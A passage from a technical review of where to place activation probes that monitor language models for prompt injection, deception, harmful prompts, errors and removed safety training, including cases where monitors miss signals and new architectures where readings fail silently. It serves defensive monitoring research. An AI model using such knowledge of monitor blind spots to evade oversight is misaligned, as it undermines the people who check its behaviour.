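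They chose these layers on the same 16 test settings they used to report the AUROCs. This probably raised the AUROCs only slightly, since the test set for GLM-5.2 alone has more than 22,000 examples. But it makes the positions of the peaks less certain. Many of the examples come from the same agent runs, and all of them come from the same 16 settings, so they provide much less independent evidence than their number implies. The signal also usually spanned several neighbouring layers.

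One of their comparisons shows that the best layer can move by a quarter of the model's depth with little change in performance. For Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, they reported layer 25 for probes trained on either English or Chinese data alone, and layer 34 for a probe trained on both. On the English test, the AUROC was 0.975 for the English probe and 0.972 for the joint one.

### Studies in which the layer hardly matters

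When performance varies little across layers, a monitor loses little even if the best layer moves a lot. The Llama layer sweeps in *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) are an example. The probes classified prompts from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset with many adversarial prompts, using the average activation over all tokens. *Beyond Linear Probes* reports F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that the probe flags.

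In Llama 3.2 3B, the linear probe's F1 on validation data ranged only from 94.2 to 95.5 across six layers between 8 and 24 (out of 28), and was highest at layer 12. In Llama 3.1 8B, it ranged from 94.9 to 96.4 across six layers between 10 and 30 (out of 32), and layer 12 was again the best. These peaks are 43% and 38% of the way through the layers, much earlier than the peaks for truth in Qwen2.5.

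On the separate test set, layer 10 of the 8B model scored 85.2 and layer 12 scored 84.8. The validation data had favored layer 12, so a developer who followed it would have lost 0.4 points. Scores in both models fell about 11 points from the validation set to the test set, so for this monitor the difference between the two sets of prompts mattered far more than the choice among these layers.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) shows a similar plateau for three concepts in one model each from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. From three eighths of the model's depth to the last layer tested, AUROC varied by at most 0.04 for any one model and concept. The paper reads activations at about 44% of each model's depth. AUROC there was never more than 0.006 below that of the best layer, and the 95% intervals for the two layers overlapped in all nine combinations of model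 and concept.

These curves help reconcile the studies, but not every curve is flat. In the Qwen2.5 truth sweep, the 1.5B model's error was 0.085 higher at the last layer than at the best layer, a larger difference than any on the plateau above 3/8 depth. Before relying on a layer carried over from another model, a developer needs to know whether the new model's curve is flat for the monitored concept.

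### What accounts for the disagreement

The best layer depends heavily on the concept being monitored. Tenney and colleagues showed in 2019 that BERT handles successive steps of language analysis at identifiable places in the network. Consistent with this, Henry found that the best layers for threat severity and specificity were at different depths, and the best layer's distance from the end differed across the three Qwen3 question sets.

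The best depth for a probe can differ even between closely related concepts. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compares probes for deception at 20% and 66% of a model's depth. When the lie involved the model's own role or a secret it was keeping, most probes had a higher AUROC at the deeper layer. For some other kinds of lie, the deeper layer did worse, possibly because it no longer encoded surface features of the text that the probe could use. There may therefore be no single layer that works best for all kinds of deception.

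The same distinction might explain why the prompt-injection peaks were so early in some models. An injected command can contain conspicuous wording, and a few layers of attention might be enough to carry that information to the last token, whereas judging whether Bruce Darnell served in the Army requires the model to retrieve a fact. This explanation is only plausible, since Dong and colleagues did not compare the two tasks in the same model.

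Token position is a less likely explanation for that contrast. Wu and Wei, like Dong and colleagues, read a template token just before the model's reply begins, yet the two studies found the best layer at very different depths in Qwen models. However, one study used Qwen2.5 and the other Qwen3.5, so changes in design or training between generations may have contributed. In the Qwen3 study, the median best layer was the same at both token positions in two models and differed by four layers in the third.

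To isolate the effect of family, researchers need to test several families on the same tasks and process their activations in the same way. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues did this in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026), training classifiers for 24 text tasks in 31 languages on activations from nine Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The best layer was at around 70% of model depth in Qwen3 and near 50% in Llama 3 and Gemma 3, and it stayed between 50% and 70% across sizes.

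These depths refer to a vector inside each layer, the normalised input to its feedforward part, whereas most monitors read the residual stream after the layer. At 60% depth, classifiers on this vector were on average 2.4 percentage points more accurate than classifiers on the last layer's residual stream. Classifiers on the residual stream at 60% depth gained only about 0.5 points, and in the smallest Llama model they lost 1.1. This may be because Odonnat and colleagues average over all the tokens in a text, so a few tokens with very large activations could dominate the average unless the model has normalised them first.

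In the residual stream, the last layer also became a worse choice relative to 60% depth as models grew, in both families. Moving from the last layer to 60% depth changed accuracy by −1.1, +0.8 and +1.3 points in the 1B, 3B and 8B Llama models, and by +0.2, +0.8 and +1.0 points in the 1B, 4B and 12B Gemma models.

There is less direct evidence about how the number of labels affects the best layer. A small training set makes every probe noisier, so it is harder to tell which layer is best. It might also change which layer is best on average, if one layer has a signal that is easy to learn and another has a fuller signal that takes more examples to learn. Wu and Wei ran the full sweep over layers only with 100,000 labels, so their results cannot separate these effects. The best layer may be different for a developer with a few hundred labels.

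Selection noise varies widely between studies. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) probed each model at twelve layers. Picking the layer with the best test accuracy, instead of choosing it on other data, raised the reported accuracy by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. An increase near the top of that range would matter when two layers differ by 0.01, but it would not explain a gap of 0.085 between the best layer and the last.

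Preprocessing can also change the results. In *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, Bouwens fitted probes to activations from four instruction-tuned models on 215 prompts in 16 categories. Some categories, such as spatial navigation and logical reasoning, became readable earlier than others, but the detailed ranking depended heavily on how Bouwens scaled the activations. Rankings from raw activations had a correlation of only 0.287 with those from standardised activations, and scaling each activation to the same length reduced the correlation to 0.101. Each category had about 13 prompts, and Bouwens limits the conclusions to broad early, middle and late phases.

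Noise plausibly explains most of the scatter among the small GPT-2 and Pythia models. It is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the early peaks for prompt injection and the late peaks for truth, because the signals there are strong. The concept being monitored and the model family probably account for much of that gap, but no study here varies both while holding token position, label count and preprocessing fixed.

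### How to choose a starting layer and a sweep

When the model family and the concept stay the same, a developer with a layer that works in one model can reasonably start the search at the same relative depth in the next. In the Qwen2.5 sweep, that depth was within three layers of the best layer in five of six moves from the smallest model. In the other move, to the 72B model, it was off by 11 layers.

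The guess is much weaker for a new concept or model family. A default of 60% depth would be close to the peaks for truth in most Qwen2.5 models, but far above the peaks for prompt injection in the three Qwen3.5 models. On a plateau like the one in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, such an error makes almost no difference. On a steeper curve, the monitor could lose a meaningful share of its detections, and the developer cannot tell which case applies without measuring a few layers.

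Some existing tools search only some of a model's layers. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) describes a check for whether someone has removed or altered a model's safety training. The check picks one layer per concept, between 40% and 80% of the model's depth. That range would contain all seven truth peaks in Qwen2.5, but it would miss the wrong-answer peak in Qwen3-32B, the Llama 3.1 8B peak for harmful prompts, and three of the four prompt-injection peaks listed above.

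A first sweep should therefore cover the whole model, though it can skip layers. Wu and Wei tested most of their last-token probes at five depths (40%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 100%), and one of these fell within about two layers of the best layer in every Qwen2.5 model. Because probes for other concepts can work best at much earlier layers, ten evenly spaced depths from 10% to 100% would be a safer default. The developer can then test every layer between the sampled depths on either side of the best one.

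Testing all the layers at once is simpler in a 32-layer model. The two-step sweep is more useful in large models because it stores fewer activations. An activation in Qwen2.5-72B has 8,192 numbers, so at 16 bits each, 100,000 examples take up about 1.6 gigabytes per layer and 131 gigabytes for all 80 layers. Storing ten layers in the first step and 14 in the second would take about 39 gigabytes, but the developer would have to run the examples through the model twice. Using fewer examples in the first step would reduce both storage and computation.

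The validation prompts should also differ from the training prompts in ways that the monitor will face in use, because the best layer may change with those differences. Odonnat and colleagues trained classifiers on clean photographs and tested them on corrupted ones, and the best depth in their 15 image models moved earlier as the corruption got worse. Language models may behave differently.

A wide sweep can also show that the choice of layer did not cause a missed detection. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* describes a safety-training check that missed two altered models. A second scan, from 20% to 90% of each model's depth, found no layer that would have fixed either miss. One model kept a high score at every layer. The other, an altered version of Gemma 2 9B, scored almost the same as the unaltered model across layers, so any rule that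 caught it by its lowest score would also have flagged the original.

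## Models in which no layer carries the signal

Sometimes a sweep over every layer finds no good place for a monitor. The cause may be too few labels, noisy labels or an unsuitable probe, but the model may also lack a readable signal for the property. Carmichael provides the most detailed evidence for this last possibility. Probes for prediction errors that a model's confidence does not reveal found almost no signal at any layer of two Llama models.

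### Separating the signal from confidence

A model's loss on a token is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 if p is 0.5 and 4.6 if p is 0.01. Loss tends to be high when the model is unsure, so a probe can predict it fairly well from the model's confidence alone. Such a probe would add nothing to a monitor, because the output already shows how confident the model is.

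Carmichael therefore used two controls: the highest probability that the model gives to any next token, and the length (norm) of the activation vector. A linear regression predicted each token's loss from these two numbers. Tokens with a higher loss than predicted got a positive label, and a linear probe learned to recognise them, mainly in Wikipedia text. The measure of success was a partial rank correlation,

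ρ_partial = corr(s − ŝ, ℓ − ℓ̂),

where s and ℓ are a token's ranks by probe score and by loss, and ŝ and ℓ̂ are the ranks that the controls predict. In words, it measures how closely the probe's scores follow the loss after removing what the controls explain in both. With a single control c, it reduces to

(ρ_sℓ − ρ_sc ρ_ℓc) / √((1 − ρ_sc²)(1 − ρ_ℓc²)).

Suppose a probe's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with loss, but confidence has a correlation of −0.6 with the scores and −0.7 with the loss. The partial correlation between the scores and the loss, controlling for confidence, is then 0.08/0.57, or only 0.14.

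The controls have a similar effect in real models. In the revised version of the study, they removed an average of 60.3% of the raw correlation across 14 models. In Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation fell from 0.650 to 0.240, almost entirely because of the confidence control. Adding a third control, the entropy of the output (how widely the model spreads its probability over the vocabulary), reduced it to 0.103. Much of the apparent hidden signal in this model was therefore also available from its output.

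Probes for wrong answers have the same problem. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) tested whether probes could predict if model-written code was correct. In DiffuCoder-7B, the probe's AUROC was 0.842, against 0.838 for a score based on output entropy. In Qwen2.5-Coder, the probe did slightly worse than the model's confidence. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that activations early in a model's reasoning added little to a baseline that included question difficulty, although they could still separate right from wrong answers to the same question.

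A developer building a monitor for wrong answers should make this comparison before choosing a layer. Otherwise the sweep may find the layer where confidence is easiest to read.

### The controlled comparison in Pythia

Carmichael's best evidence that a model can lack the signal comes from Pythia, a suite of models trained with the same text, tokenizer and type of optimiser at every size. The table includes the number of attention heads, the parallel units in each layer that gather information from earlier tokens. For the last column, Carmichael trained a small neural network to predict the same target from the model's final activation, and used its predictions as another control.

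| Pythia model | Layers | Heads | Width | Partial correlation | With the final-activation control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 8 | 512 | 0.301 | 0.147 |
| 160M | 12 | 12 | 768 | 0.382 | 0.169 |
| 410M | 24 | 16 | 1,024 | 0.105 | 0.043 |
| 1B | 16 | 8 | 2,048 | 0.246 | 0.120 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 2,048 | 0.106 | 0.003 |
| 1.4B, deduplicated text | 24 | 16 | 2,048 | 0.100 | −0.012 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 2,560 | 0.208 | 0.088 |
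| 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 4,096 | 0.240 | 0.110 |
| 12B | 36 | 40 | 5,120 | 0.238 | 0.097 |

The three runs with 24 layers and 16 heads all scored about 0.10, while the other six scored between 0.21 and 0.38. Size does not explain the gap, because the 1B model is between the two sizes that scored low and kept its signal. Width does not explain it either, since the 1B and 1.4B models are equally wide.

The low-scoring models stayed around 0.10 at every layer, so choosing another layer did not help. Carmichael also tried nonlinear probes, small neural networks with one hidden layer. On a separate test set, these raised the score from 0.126 to 0.139 in the 410M model and from 0.129 to 0.172 in the 1.4B model, still below the range of the other six models. A weak signal remained. At layer 17 of the 1.4B model, ten probes trained on shuffled labels scored no higher than 0.051, about half the real probe's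 score.

Carmichael's significance test gives p = 0.036, the 1 in 28 chance that two sizes picked at random from the eight would be the two lowest. That figure is right only if Carmichael singled out the combination of 24 layers and 16 heads before seeing the results. The 2.8B and 6.9B models also share a depth and a head count, and the chance that either matching pair would be the two lowest is 2 in 28, or 7%. The run on deduplicated text is more persuasive because it is a separate training run with the same result. But the suite has no model with 24 layers and a different number of heads, so it cannot show which of the two matters.

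### How the signal fades during training

Carmichael also measured the 1B and 1.4B models at ten points in training, recomputing the losses and fitting new probes each time. The table shows eight of those points.

| Training step | Pythia-1B | Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.315 | 0.297 |
| 1,000 | 0.303 | 0.314 |
| 8,000 | 0.242 | 0.156 |
| 16,000 | 0.134 | 0.123 |
| 32,000 | 0.252 | 0.113 |
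| 64,000 | 0.257 | 0.214 |
| 128,000 | 0.206 | 0.125 |
| 143,000 (end) | 0.246 | 0.106 |

Both models carried the signal early in training but had lost much of it by step 16,000. The signal recovered in the 1B model but was weak in the 1.4B model at the end of training. Over the same period, the 1.4B model became far better at predicting text. A design with 24 layers and 16 heads can therefore carry the signal, and further training can weaken it even as the model improves.

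The decline is uneven. At step 64,000 the 1.4B model was back at 0.214, and stopping there would have put both models in the group with the signal. The standard deviation of 0.006 that Carmichael reports for the final 1.4B model covers only differences between probes trained from different random starting points, not the much larger swings between checkpoints. The close agreement of the three low runs is unlikely to be luck, but the boundary between the two groups is less certain than it appears from the final scores.

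It is also unclear whether the 1.4B model lost information about its errors. Training rewards a model for using any such information to adjust its predictions. As the model does this, more of the information should show up in its confidence, which the partial correlation controls for. The score could then fall even if the activations still held the same information. Carmichael describes the signal as erased, but the measurements do not rule out this alternative.

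The best layer also moved during training. In the 1.4B model, it went from layers 17–18 to layers 10–13 and back to layer 17, though its position means little when every layer scores about 0.10.

Other properties usually become easier to read during training. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) tracked 12 concepts related to words, grammar and meaning across 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. Probe performance usually rose throughout, even though the 410M model is one of Carmichael's low cases.

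*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested how well a middle-layer probe could read a link that the prompt sets up between items. Accuracy rose steadily during training in Pythia-1.4B, but ended no better than chance in the 160M model. Carmichael's results show the opposite pattern, with the strongest signal in the suite at 160M and almost none at 1.4B. Whether a model is readable therefore depends on the property being measured.

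Evidence that signals fade can also depend on the method. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) looked for features in the matrix that turns a model's last activation into token scores. When the analysis included checkpoints from near the start of training, 24.1% of the features in Pythia-1B peaked early and then decayed, but only 0.02% did when it began at step 256. Carmichael used a different kind of measurement and found a decline without using any checkpoint before step 256.

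### Comparisons between model families

Carmichael found a similar split outside Pythia. Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.263 and Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.091, and the scores of the seven probes trained on each model did not overlap. Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters scored between 0.21 and 0.28. The 1B Llama model scored 0.286 and the 8B model scored 0.093.

These comparisons are weaker evidence about the cause, because the developers used different text, tokenizers and training procedures, any of which might explain why the Llama models score lower. The comparisons also count against reading the study's title, *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, to mean that architecture alone determines it. Mistral 7B, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B all have 32 layers, 32 heads and a width of 4,096, yet they scored 0.313, 0.240 and 0.093. Carmichael accepts that the training recipe matters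 too. A developer therefore cannot tell from a model's published dimensions whether it will carry the signal.

The two groups are also less distinct here than in Pythia. Gemma 3 4B scored 0.191, between the two groups. Gemma 3 1B had the highest score, 0.388, but a probe with random weights scored 0.213 on that model. Another of Carmichael's measurements put the trained probe at 0.216. No independent replication of the study or reply to it appears to have been published.

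### Other signals in the same models

Carmichael's target is narrow, and even a strong score may be of limited practical use. One test counted every token with above-median loss as an error and measured the share of these errors that the probe flagged but a confidence monitor missed. When each monitor flagged 10% of tokens, that share was 9.8% in Qwen2.5-7B and 9.7% in Llama 3.1 8B, although the two models had very different partial correlations. A monitor that flagged tokens at random would have caught 8.1%, according to a calculation for GPT-2. Other models differed more, with 11.4% in Mistral 7B and 8.4% in Llama 3.2 3B. But in three chat models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B, the probe was close to chance at spotting the model's confident false statements.

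A low score on this target is also weak evidence about how well other monitors will work. In sweeps by Oldfield and colleagues, probes for harmful prompts worked well across the middle and later layers of Llama 3.1 8B.

Fabricated facts are a closer comparison, since they are also errors that the model may make with confidence. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations, using labels from a Claude model with web search. On long answers from the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe about 95% of the way up the model had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.76 for the best of three confidence measures. On short trivia answers, though, output entropy did slightly better than the linear probe (0.94 against 0.92).

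Carmichael measured the low score on the base version of the model, but instruction tuning is unlikely to explain the whole contrast. Tuning changed the score by less than 0.04 in five of the six Qwen2.5 and Mistral models that Carmichael tested, although those models all had the signal before tuning.

*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) studied Pythia-1.4B itself, training a linear probe to predict which of the tokens it was unsure about Pythia-12B would be nearly certain about. All the tokens had similar output entropy in the smaller model, so entropy was of little help in separating them. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, against 0.59 for the best threshold on entropy. The task was easier than real monitoring because it left out tokens on which the larger model was only moderately sure. Still, a probe can read from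 Pythia-1.4B which of its uncertainties a better model could resolve, even though Carmichael's probes could barely detect its errors.

### What a failed sweep can show

A failed sweep shows that one kind of probe, with a given set of labels, did not find the property at any layer tested. In two cases in Carmichael's own data, the sweep failed although the signal was there.

A probe can score low because it had too little training data. With up to 450 training tokens for each number in the activation, probes on Qwen2.5-0.5B scored about 0.15. The score rose to 0.215 at 600 tokens per number and 0.248 at 1,000. Scores at the smaller budgets varied very little between probes, so the variation could not be used to detect that they needed more data. Carmichael reports that the low-scoring models stayed low even with budgets above this kind of threshold, and the two larger Llama models each had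 more than a million training tokens.

A probe's training text can also make a model appear to have no signal. In Qwen2.5-7B, probes trained on C4, a large and noisy collection of web pages, scored −0.029 on C4 text, while a probe trained on Wikipedia scored 0.191 on the same text.

A mismatch between training and test data can also hide a signal. In *DECK* (2026), probes for correct answers in Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.70–0.74 (chance is 0.5) on held-out trivia questions at all four layers tested. On a different set of questions, the same probes scored near chance at most of those layers.

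The size of the test set determines how much a poor score rules out. Suppose the best layer has an AUROC of 0.52 on 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. The standard error is about 0.03, so the developer can be fairly confident that this probe's true AUROC is below 0.60. With 20 prompts of each kind, the standard error is about 0.09 and the true AUROC could be 0.70. Neither test measures how well a probe trained on better data would do.

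Before concluding that no layer carries the signal, a developer can check the pipeline by running the same sweep on a property known to be readable. Doubling the training set shows whether more data still raises the score, and a second source of labelled text can expose a problem with the first. A small nonlinear probe also takes little compute to train. If the score stays near chance after these checks, refitting the same kind of probe at another layer is unlikely to produce a usable monitor. The property might still be readable from several layers together, which Carmichael did not test, or from the model's output.

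## Looped, multi-stream, state-space and mixture-of-experts models

A sweep over every layer assumes that a model runs each layer once and produces one activation vector per token at each layer. Several newer designs break this assumption by running the same layers repeatedly on each token, carrying several vectors in parallel, or keeping a second kind of internal state. Before searching for the best layer in such a model, a developer has to decide which activations or states the monitor could read, and at which points in the computation.

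| Design | Example | What a reading position needs |
|---|---|---|
| Looped | Ouro | A layer and a loop number |
| Multi-stream | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | A layer, and a stream or a rule for combining streams |
| Attention residuals | Kimi K3 | A layer, and a choice between its input and its output |
| State-space | Mamba | A layer, and a choice between the residual stream and the recurrent state |
| Hybrid | Jamba | The same as for state-space models, but only some layers have a recurrent state |
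| Mixture-of-experts | OLMoE | A layer, and a choice between the residual stream and the routing |

### Looped models: a layer and a loop number

A looped model passes each token through the same block of layers several times. The 2.6-billion-parameter version of Ouro has 48 layers with a width of 2,048 and runs the whole stack four times. The output of the last layer on one loop becomes the input of the first layer on the next. Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters, loops only part of its stack. Two layers run once at the start, a core of four layers repeats as many times as the user chooses, and two more layers run once at the end.

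Ouro runs its 48 layers four times, so "layer 24" refers to four different activations. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) number the activations in the order the model computes them. Counting from one, the position is 48 × (loop − 1) + layer. Layer 24 is therefore an eighth of the way through the 192 steps on the first loop and seven eighths of the way on the fourth. Huginn's number of repeats is adjustable. It performs 68 layer computations with 16 repeats and 132 with 32, so the same relative depth can fall on a different repeat.

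Wang and Reid warn that a standard recorder attached to a layer of a looped model keeps only the activation from the last pass and gives no error message. A developer who meant to read loop 2 of Ouro would get loop 4 instead.

### Moving a probe between Ouro's loops

The most detailed probing results come from *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, first posted in July 2026 and since revised. Its probes, at layers 8, 16 and 24 on each of Ouro's four loops, rank finished answers to a question by quality. For two answers A and B, the score is w·(h_A − h_B), where h_A and h_B are activations averaged over tokens. The questions cover maths, coding, logic, general reasoning and alignment. The test set had 600 groups of answers, and picking at random would find one of the best answers in a group 28% of the time.

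On the first loop, the probes' top choice was one of the best choices 40–43% of the time. On the second loop, this rose to 56–58%. On the third, the probe at layer 8, a sixth of the way up the stack, reached 63%, about as good as the probes at layers 36 and 47 on the fourth loop (64% and 61%). A probe could therefore read from an early layer, provided that it did so on a late enough loop.

Probes trained on loops 2 and 3 also worked unchanged on loop 4, within 2 points of probes trained there. Probes from loop 1 were 11 to 21 points worse. The study concludes that the direction is largely the same on every loop, but the signal is faint on the first, so a probe trained there estimates the direction poorly. In support of this, probes from loop 4 did about as well on loop 1 as probes trained there. The differences were −2 points at layer 16 and +1 at layer 24, both within the margin of error,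 and about −5 at layer 8. An unrelated direction would have lowered the score by 12 to 15 points.

The absolute scores need some caution because probes trained on shuffled labels scored 33–42%, above the 28% expected by chance, and the study contains no explanation for this. At layer 8, the real probe scored only 6 points higher than its shuffled-label control on the first loop, compared with 19 points higher on the fourth.

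The ranking task also hides shifts in the scores. If a loop adds the same vector to every activation, that vector cancels out in h_A − h_B. A developer who moves a monitor between loops would therefore have to check the alarm threshold separately.

Three other Ouro checkpoints showed the same rise across loops, including a smaller one with 1.4 billion parameters. In Huginn, accuracy rose from 33% after the first repeat to 44% after the eighth, and a probe trained on the first repeat lost 9 points when applied to the eighth. Huginn averaged 32 repeats in training, so these tests cover only the early part of its computation. Probes can also read answer quality without looping. On MiniCPM-2B, a standard 40-layer transformer, they reached 54% on a larger version of the test, compared with 63% for Ouro.

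### Why linear maps fail between Ouro's loops

If a probe works on several loops, it is tempting to assume that the model simply carries the information forward from one to the next. Wang and Reid tested this with a Jacobian lens, a matrix that estimates how a small change in an activation affects a later one, averaged over 1,000 text excerpts:

J = E[∂h_later / ∂h_earlier].

Multiplying an earlier activation by J gives a linear estimate of what it contributes to the later one. The model's output head can then convert this estimate into token scores.

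One prompt begins a sentence about the currency of a country shaped like a boot, without naming Italy. In Qwen3.6-27B, a non-looped model, the map carried the concept of Italy across 39 layers. In Ouro, it carried the concept across 11 to 23 layers within a loop but not from loop 2 to loop 3, although the activations in both loops contained it. When the map was applied to the loop 2 activation, the Italy component of the result was only about a tenth as strong as in loop 3's own activation.

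Wang and Reid attribute the failure to Ouro's training, which applies the output head at the end of every loop and rewards correct predictions there. Each loop therefore converts its results into a form close to the next token, and the next loop rebuilds the concept from that form. They traced only this one prompt across the boundary in detail, but their attempts to change Ouro's behaviour are consistent with this explanation. An edit to the activations had to cover all the remaining loops, because each loop tended to restore the original content.

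Huginn's training supervises only the final output, and its concepts stay readable through all 16 repeats tested. But each map works only over the last one or two repeats before its target. For a prompt about the capital of the country famous for sushi, the map aimed at repeat 8 recovered "Tokyo" at repeat 7, and the one aimed at repeat 12 recovered it at repeats 10 and 11. Huginn also feeds an encoding of the input back into its core on every repeat. When Wang and Reid stopped this, the answer became unreadable within one repeat, so the model seems to keep recomputing the concept from the input.

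The maps could fail even though the probes transferred between loops. A frozen probe at layer 16 works only if each loop rebuilds the information along the same direction at that layer, while the lens works only if there is a linear route from one loop's activation to the next. Wang and Reid also found that maps for the same stretch of layers in different loops of Ouro had an average cosine similarity of 0.885, compared with 0.555 for random pairs. So it is reasonable to try a frozen probe on another loop. A linear map across the loop boundary looks less promising, although one fitted directly to pairs of activations might do better than an average derivative.

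### How many loops a concept needs

The first loop on which a monitor can work also depends on how the developer trained the model. Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, trained small looped models, with a width of 192, on made-up biographies. They measured how well a trained readout could recover a fact after each loop, in bits:

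M = log₂K − cross-entropy,

where K is the number of possible answers. A birth city chosen from 200 is worth 7.64 bits.

A model with four loops reached 95% of its final score halfway through its computation when it had to remember 20,000 people. With 100,000 people, it reached that level only after 94% of the computation, although its final score was almost the same. This delay depended on supervising only the last loop. When Massoli and colleagues supervised every loop and gave each its own readout, nearly all the information was readable after the first loop in all eight configurations they tested.

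Ouro's training also supervises every loop, yet answer quality was hard to read from the first loop. The difference may depend on how much computation the task requires. In Wang and Reid's readings of Ouro, "Paris" was the top token by the end of loop 1 for a simple question about the Eiffel Tower. For the boot prompt, "Italy" didn't appear until loop 2, and the answer to 47 + 38 didn't settle until loop 4. A monitor for conspicuous wording might therefore work on the first loop, while a monitor that has to judge a claim would need a later loop. Nobody seems to have compared the two.

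A monitor placed at the relative depth that works in an ordinary transformer may also be too late in a looped one. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) trained models to follow links around a ring of 16 points. In a four-layer block looped eight times, the intermediate points became readable a few layers apart, and the answer to a four-link question was readable by layer 16 of 32. In a 32-layer model without loops that solved the same task, the intermediate points and the answer only became readable between layers 26 and 30.

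No known study tests a safety probe on a looped model. *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another* (2026) examines safety at different loop counts, using a classifier to judge whether Ouro's written answers are harmful. If the harmfulness of the answers does vary with loop count, a probe trained on the model's behaviour would need labels collected at the loop count in use.

### Multi-stream models: several vectors in place of one

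A model with hyper-connections carries n residual streams at once, so the state for each token is a matrix X with n rows and d columns. The model updates it as

X_(l+1) = R_l X_l + p_lᵀ F_l(q_l X_l).

F_l is an attention or feedforward block. The n read weights in q_l combine the streams into the block's input vector, and the n write weights in p_l spread the block's output over the streams. The n × n matrix R_l mixes the old streams. With one stream and all these weights equal to 1, the formula reduces to the ordinary running sum.

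In *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters and four streams of width 4,096. The model uses a constrained version of the design, in which R_l has no negative entries and each of its rows and columns sums to 1. Each of the model's 43 layers contains an attention block and a feedforward block with separate updates, so "position 20" could mean the 20th of 43 layers or the 20th of 86 blocks.

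A linear probe could read this state in at least three ways:

| What the probe reads | Score | Weights in DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| One stream | w·x₁ + b | 4,096 |
| The sum of the streams | w·(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄) + b | 4,096 |
| All streams, concatenated | w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ + w₃·x₃ + w₄·x₄ + b | 16,384 |

The concatenated probe can reproduce either of the others, but it has four times as many weights to learn from the same labels. The sum can lose a signal entirely. If harmful prompts move stream 1 by D and stream 2 by −D, the sum does not change.

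The sum also has an advantage. Because each column of R_l sums to 1, mixing moves information between streams without changing their total. If c_l is the sum of the write weights, the total follows

sum_(l+1) = sum_l + c_l F_l(q_l X_l),

which is close to the update of an ordinary residual stream. The total also does not depend on how the streams are numbered. Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, point out that renumbering the streams, together with their weights, leaves the model's computation unchanged. Stream 2 in one model therefore need not correspond to stream 2 in another that a developer trained separately.

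Stream numbers may not keep the same meaning even within one model. *cmHC* (2026) reports that the mixing matrix tends to stay near whichever permutation its initial values favour. If that permutation swaps streams 1 and 2, a signal would move from one to the other at each layer with such a matrix, and a single-stream probe would have to switch streams to keep reading it.

### Do the streams hold different information?

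How much a single-stream probe would miss seems to depend on the model. In the small models that Alimaskina and colleagues trained, one stream supplied most of the input to each block and received most of its output. From layer 4 onward, that stream also held most of the interpretable features they recovered, so a probe on it alone might do well.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash has no such dominant stream. Zhao and colleagues found that a typical block used about two of the four streams, and that the most used streams changed with depth. Stream 0 or 1 was the most heavily read in 32 of the 44 blocks in layers 0–21, while stream 2 or 3 was the most heavily read in 36 of the 42 blocks in layers 22–42. The streams also held substantially different vectors, with an average cosine similarity of 0.404 after the first layer. If a probe is moved from layer 10 to layer 30 but kept on stream 0, it could end up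 on a stream that later blocks hardly use.

The streams exchange most of their information early. Zhao and colleagues found that switching off mixing in layers 0–21 raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, by 41%, while switching it off in layers 22–42 raised it by only 1.9%. In *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, Liu, Zhang and Li (2026) also found very little mixing in a 28-layer model with 0.75 billion parameters, where the similarity between streams was almost the same as in a version without mixing. A signal that one stream carries late in such a model will probably stay in that stream.

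Streams with similar activations are not always interchangeable. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) set two streams of a 781-million-parameter model to zero, then restored one and measured how much of the damage to the model's predictions was repaired. When the pair was streams 0 and 2, restoring either one repaired 75–81% of the damage. Streams 1 and 3 had fairly similar activations, but restoring stream 3 repaired 82% and restoring stream 1 only 67%.

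These experiments measure which streams the model uses, but a stream with little effect on the output could still hold a clear signal for a monitor. Some developers may also give streams separate roles on purpose. *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) assigns different training objectives to different streams. *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (2026), which uses multiple streams for fine-tuning, applies the logit lens to each stream and reports limited evidence that one stream dominates.

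We found no safety probe for a multi-stream model, and so no measurements of whether it is best to probe individual streams, their sum or their concatenation. A developer can fit all three kinds of probe at every sampled layer, using the same recorded activations, and choose among them on validation data.

### Attention residuals: a weighted average replaces the sum

In an ordinary transformer, the input to layer l is the token's embedding v₀ plus the outputs v₁, v₂ and so on of all earlier layers:

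h_l = v₀ + v₁ + … + v_(l−1).

Attention residuals replace this sum with a weighted average that each layer computes for itself:

h_l = a₀v₀ + a₁v₁ + … + a_(l−1)v_(l−1),

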